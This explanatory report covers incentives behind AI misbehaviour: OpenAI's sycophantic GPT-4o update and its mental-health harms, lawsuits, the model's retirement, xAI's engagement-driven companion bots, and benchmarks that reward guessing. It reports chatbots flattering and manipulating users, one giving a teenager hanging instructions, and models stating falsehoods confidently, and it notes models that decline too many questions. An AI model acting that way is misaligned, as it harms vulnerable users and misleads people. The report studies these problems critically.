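Some staff had worried about this kind of product long before. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model for Replika, an app in which people create artificial friends, and its policy researchers saw users become dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, one of those researchers, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

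In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns but not for signs of distress.

### How much harm the model did

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for hanging himself.

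HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that lasted weeks or months. The cases also don't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The Human Line Project, a support group, says most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model on the most popular chatbot for much of that time, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

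After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, it estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15 percent showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. Many of the first group would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, but a chatbot that agrees with everything could still make their delusions worse.

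Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but the result still gives a company with a usage target reason to doubt that more use always means a better product.

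### A new reward and new launch checks

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before every launch and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. If it has kept this promise, its testers' concerns can now block a launch, which they could not do in April. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to check them.

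The next major model, GPT-5, provides better evidence. It replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and in training it OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the formula above, this would be like subtracting a penalty from the flattering reply's reward. With a penalty of 0.2, the flattering reply would score 1.2 when w is 1, and the honest reply would again score higher, at 1.3.

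OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones.

A model trained to raise a score can improve more on that score than in real conversations, and Georgetown Law warns that subtler flattery may be harder to detect. But psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. It recognized mental health problems better, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI, which had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, said an October update reduced poor responses in sensitive conversations by a further 65 to 80 percent.

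There is less evidence on later models. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported in February 2026 that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model. Its successors up to that point had therefore scored lower, though the ranking doesn't show by how much.

### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold, and the company quickly restored the old one for paying subscribers. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

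User pressure works quickly on a company that watches approval and return rates, but it pushes the company toward whatever users like. In April, users complained about flattery from a model that called bad ideas brilliant, and their pressure made ChatGPT safer. When users protested in August because they missed a model that had made them feel understood, OpenAI brought it back, despite having found it more sycophantic than its replacement.

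Most theories of lock-in concern people inside an organization, such as a manager defending a past decision. Here the resistance came from customers, and the product had created it. GPT-4o mirrored and encouraged people, and some became so attached to it that moving to a safer model felt like losing a friend. One user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

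Attachment to an old model also affects the numbers a company uses to judge its replacement. Suppose that 980 of every 1,000 users return on half of all days, whichever model they get. The other 20 are attached to the old model and return on 90 percent of days with it, but on only 40 percent with the new one. On an average day, 490 + 18 = 508 people would use the old model, compared with 490 + 8 = 498 for the new one. Those 20 people alone reduce daily use by about 2 percent. That is a large loss by industry standards, since YouTube's typical improvement raised watch time by 0.2 percent. The test doesn't measure whether those 20 people were better or worse off with the old model.

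The people the model hurt most are the least likely to complain, because some have died and others still believe what it told them. The people it comforted can organize, and more than 20,000 signed petitions to keep it.

Some users had good reasons to want GPT-4o kept. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Other users needed the model for creative writing and weren't emotionally attached to it. Removing it could harm some people, so a careful company might have hesitated even if revenue didn't matter to it.

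Altman told Platformer in August that only "a very small percentage" of people had such relationships with a model. But in a public question-and-answer session in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that some users loved the model, that it was harming others, and that paying adults would keep access for now. This nearly meets the definition of lock-in, since the person in charge acknowledged the harm and kept the product available. OpenAI limited exposure by keeping GPT-5 as the default and requiring people to select GPT-4o from a menu for each new chat.

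By January 2026 only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Defaults had helped move people to a safer product, although at Instagram they had kept most teenagers from using safety tools. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that few people still used it and that newer models now had more of the warmth its fans wanted. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI also acted because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Software developers could still build products on GPT-4o through a separate OpenAI service, which the announcement didn't affect.

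### Growth goals after GPT-5

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5 came out, said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. But the company also tracked how regularly people came back, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. Return visits don't distinguish someone with a new coding problem from someone who can't stop discussing a delusion.

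In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, saying that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history. He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo that listed goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year. Daily use was therefore still a company goal after OpenAI had changed the training reward and promised a stricter launch rule.

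Faster answers or fewer mistakes could also bring people back, so this doesn't mean the company met its goal by restoring flattery. Still, OpenAI wrote that complaints from GPT-4o's fans had "directly shaped" two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said the next model, GPT-5.3 Instant, also reflected users' feedback on tone and conversational flow.

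In December Altman went further and declared a "code red", which delayed plans for advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT (Fortune (2025)). Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, quotes the memo, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. It called for "better use of user signals" and aimed to top LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. Tangermann infers that OpenAI was risking more sycophancy to boost engagement, though training on user signals can also reduce a model's mistakes. Still, those signals include the kind that went wrong in April, and the leaderboard can reward flattery for the same reason.

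OpenAI introduced advertising on ChatGPT's free plan and its Go plan a few days before it removed GPT-4o, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays the same for one hour of chat as for 50, and the extra hours raise OpenAI's computing costs. But if a free user sees an advertisement every few messages, each extra hour brings in money. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that its goals matched its users' because people who got real help would subscribe. That argument is weaker when the revenue comes from advertisements.

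### Seconds of conversation at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI appears to have tried more openly to increase the time users spent with its chatbot, Grok. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, report that in meeting after meeting in 2025, Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. This claim rests on two anonymous sources, and neither Musk nor xAI responded to the reporters' detailed questions.

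The instructions that xAI gave its companion chatbots are firmer evidence, because The Washington Post obtained and verified them from code on Grok's website. One companion, Ani, was told to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and act extremely jealous. Another was told to ask a fun question or tell a random story if the conversation stalled. xAI had written down the behavior it wanted, whereas OpenAI's model had learned to flatter users from ratings.

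Staff at X, Musk's social network, had also warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. In the weeks around New Year 2026, Grok produced many sexualized images of real people, and authorities in California, Britain and the European Union began investigations. X and xAI then restricted such images where they were illegal, but the restrictions didn't address the measure of conversation time. Users didn't act as a check on the company either, since downloads of Grok rose 72 percent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December.

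### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and by the end of November it had added alerts for parents and reminders to take breaks. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing. Lawyers for the plaintiffs credit the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to act. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to retire GPT-4o, but OpenAI had first tried to retire it in August 2025, and falling use had made the decision easier by January.

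Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

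The April update supports part of that charge. OpenAI chose HH, a version that brought people back more often, over the objections of staff who found it too agreeable. But the public evidence doesn't show that anyone set out to make users dependent, and the fact that OpenAI quickly withdrew HH suggests that no one did. OpenAI will find it harder to defend the months after October 2025, when it kept offering paying customers a model that its chief executive had said was harming some users.

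The Raine case may produce a public ruling on sycophancy before any of these state suits does. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that the case was heading for a jury.

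## Benchmarks that reward guessing

OpenAI could change the reward that had led ChatGPT to flatter people because it controlled that reward. But no single company controls the grading of benchmarks, the shared sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so answering "I don't know" scores no better than making something up.

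In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this grading helps explain why chatbots still hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and were criticizing a practice of their own employer.

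### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Some hallucinations come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a model fresh from this stage will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

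Later training is supposed to remove such errors, but developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores. Under ordinary grading, a guess can raise a score but never lower it. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, an answer that has a probability p of being right is worth, on average,

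p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer the model is 60 percent confident in has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should say it doesn't know. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value at 60% confidence | Value at 80% confidence |
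|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties like these are an old idea. Some American college entrance exams used to deduct points for wrong answers, and engineers were studying the trade-off between errors and refusals by 1970. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that the field should change how it grades its main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests get too little attention.

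### Ten popular benchmarks

The researchers looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

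Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards belongs to a larger project that also includes tests where "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer. But developers advertise their scores on the benchmarks in the sample, and Google and OpenAI had both published results on several of them.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

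### A fix that lowers the score

In April 2026 the journal Nature published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on four leading models. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then check whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model declined to answer. The published scores imply roughly these results:

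| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. With a one-point penalty, all four scores rose.

The researchers then stated the grading rule in each question, which made the fix worthwhile at every penalty they tried. But without the fix, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the penalty evidently isn't enough if a model is overconfident.

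The experiment shows that a useful fix can look bad when models are scored on accuracy. It doesn't show that any company has rejected a fix for that reason, and this case has no equivalent of the Facebook memo about reshares.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025 that penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty gives models "(and the labs training them)" a reason to attempt every question. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer without searching the web. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

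The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it had reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

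All three companies compete on much the same benchmarks, and Google released a model that rarely guesses, so ordinary grading can't be forcing any of them to release one that does. But the spread in rates doesn't show that grading has no effect, because nobody knows what the rates would be if the main benchmarks had always penalized errors. It also doesn't show whether the companies differ in their goals, their training methods or both.

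The rate is also easy to misread. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12 wrong answers out of the 20 questions it didn't get right, or 60 percent. Another model gets 40 right and 24 wrong, and declines 36. Its rate is only 24 out of 60, or 40 percent, even though it gave twice as many wrong answers.

The actual results are similar. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score, 67, with 79 percent of its answers right. It must have got about 12 percent wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8 percent, and a program that always said "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. The rate also varies with settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort.

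OpenAI's record suggests that a company can reduce guessing without giving up accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92 percent, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51 percent in September 2026 and answered slightly more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59 percent isn't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed many easy questions in October. Still, for most of the year after its researchers had explained the problem, OpenAI was selling models that nearly always guessed when they didn't know the answer.

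### Why companies keep reporting the old scores

A score is hard to interpret unless other models were tested on the same questions under the same rules. When Artificial Analysis changed its questions in October, most models' scores fell, and the firm had to explain that the models hadn't got worse. A developer that changes the grading also can't compare its new models with its earlier ones unless it tests the earlier ones again. Money isn't much of an obstacle, since the Nature paper's whole experiment on four models cost about $2,800.

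Publicity matters more. Developers often use accuracy as SimpleQA's headline result, though its creators didn't intend that. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Some announcements now include hallucination rates, but a company can choose which one to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent and then, within hours, 2 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 51 percent, so its rate and OpenAI's must measure quite different things.

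A company that adopts the fix alone can fall behind its rivals in accuracy. In the Nature experiment, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied at 49 percent accuracy. If OpenAI alone had adopted the fix, GPT-5 would have dropped to 42 percent and fallen behind Grok 4, even though it would have given less than a third as many wrong answers. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* concludes that changing the measures requires coordination across the industry.

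Path dependence explains why benchmarks that reward guessing persist better than most theories of lock-in do. A chief executive can order a change within one company, but no one can make universities, leaderboards and competing companies all switch together. Meta's settlement let its rivals accept the same limits under the states' supervision, whereas no one supervises benchmarks in this way.

The field often replaces its benchmarks, as the performance paradox predicts. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how the firm dropped knowledge tests on which models were all scoring well and added harder business tasks. But new questions can be graded the old way. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, still gives no credit for "I don't know".

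### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Some companies also have a reason to keep a flawed leaderboard, since its rules favor them. One example is Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena, which OpenAI set out to top in its "code red" memo. Anyone can vote there between two answers, without knowing which models wrote them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead over a rival wins about 64 percent of votes against it instead of half.

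Part of the gain from submitting several variants and publishing only the best score is luck. Suppose ten identical models each have a true score of 1,300, and chance typically moves a measured score by about 20 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 1,331, so a company that publishes only that score gains about 31 points without improving anything. The researchers confirmed on the real site that submitting several variants could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

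They also found that the site showed voters proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the proprietary models, which gave the developers of those models more data on what voters like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. This conclusion goes further than the study did, but it is a fair warning against treating votes as a measure of accuracy.

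No company could fix this alone either, because a developer that tested one model and published its score would be competing with developers that tested ten and published only the best score.

### Objections to the guessing argument

A model that declines to answer too often is also a bad product. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. If benchmarks gave too much credit for declining, developers might train models to say "I don't know" even when the models know the answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about invented concepts, found that models that often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Some of what looks like honesty about the limits of a model's knowledge may therefore be a general tendency to decline questions.

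But the same study gives some support to Kalai and colleagues. Models hallucinated 33 percent of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but only 16 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. So models often describe something they could have identified as fictitious, as the guessing argument would predict.

The argument is weaker for work that is easy to check. A programmer can test a software fix and discard it if it fails, so an attempt with a 30 percent chance of success may be well worth having. Artificial Analysis accepts this for coding and objects mainly to guessing on factual questions. Kalai and colleagues would change SWE-bench too. That seems harder to justify when a test catches the failure, though a bad patch that passes a weak test could still do damage.

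The penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to choose. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit could kill someone. Stating the penalty in the question avoids this problem in a test, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model could learn to be careful only when the question states a penalty.

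Better models may mislead people less often even if benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. A model that gets 95 percent of questions right and guesses at the rest gives fewer wrong answers than one that gets half right. But OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no answer a model could find. People may also check a model's answers less once it is nearly always right.

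### Benchmarks that have changed their grading

Some benchmark indexes have begun to reward models for avoiding hallucination. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which developers and journalists often quote, is an average of nine tests that now include AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucination 5 percent.

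Even that smaller weight can make guessing a bad policy. Suppose a model can answer 70 percent of the questions correctly without guessing. If it declines the rest, it earns 7 index points for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucination, for a total of 12. If it guesses at the rest and gets half of them right, its accuracy rises to 85 percent, which earns 8.5 points. But it earns nothing for avoiding hallucination, because it gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right. Its total is therefore 3.5 points lower than if it had declined. However, HLE-Diamond makes up another 10 percent of the same index and still has no penalty for wrong guesses.

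Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives AI agents 120 tasks. Since version 1.1, it has checked their work against the source documents and given no credit for work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This strongly discourages inventing a citation in work that is otherwise complete. But work that misses any requirement also gets no credit, so if an agent can't find a fact that the task requires, admitting it may earn no more than making it up.
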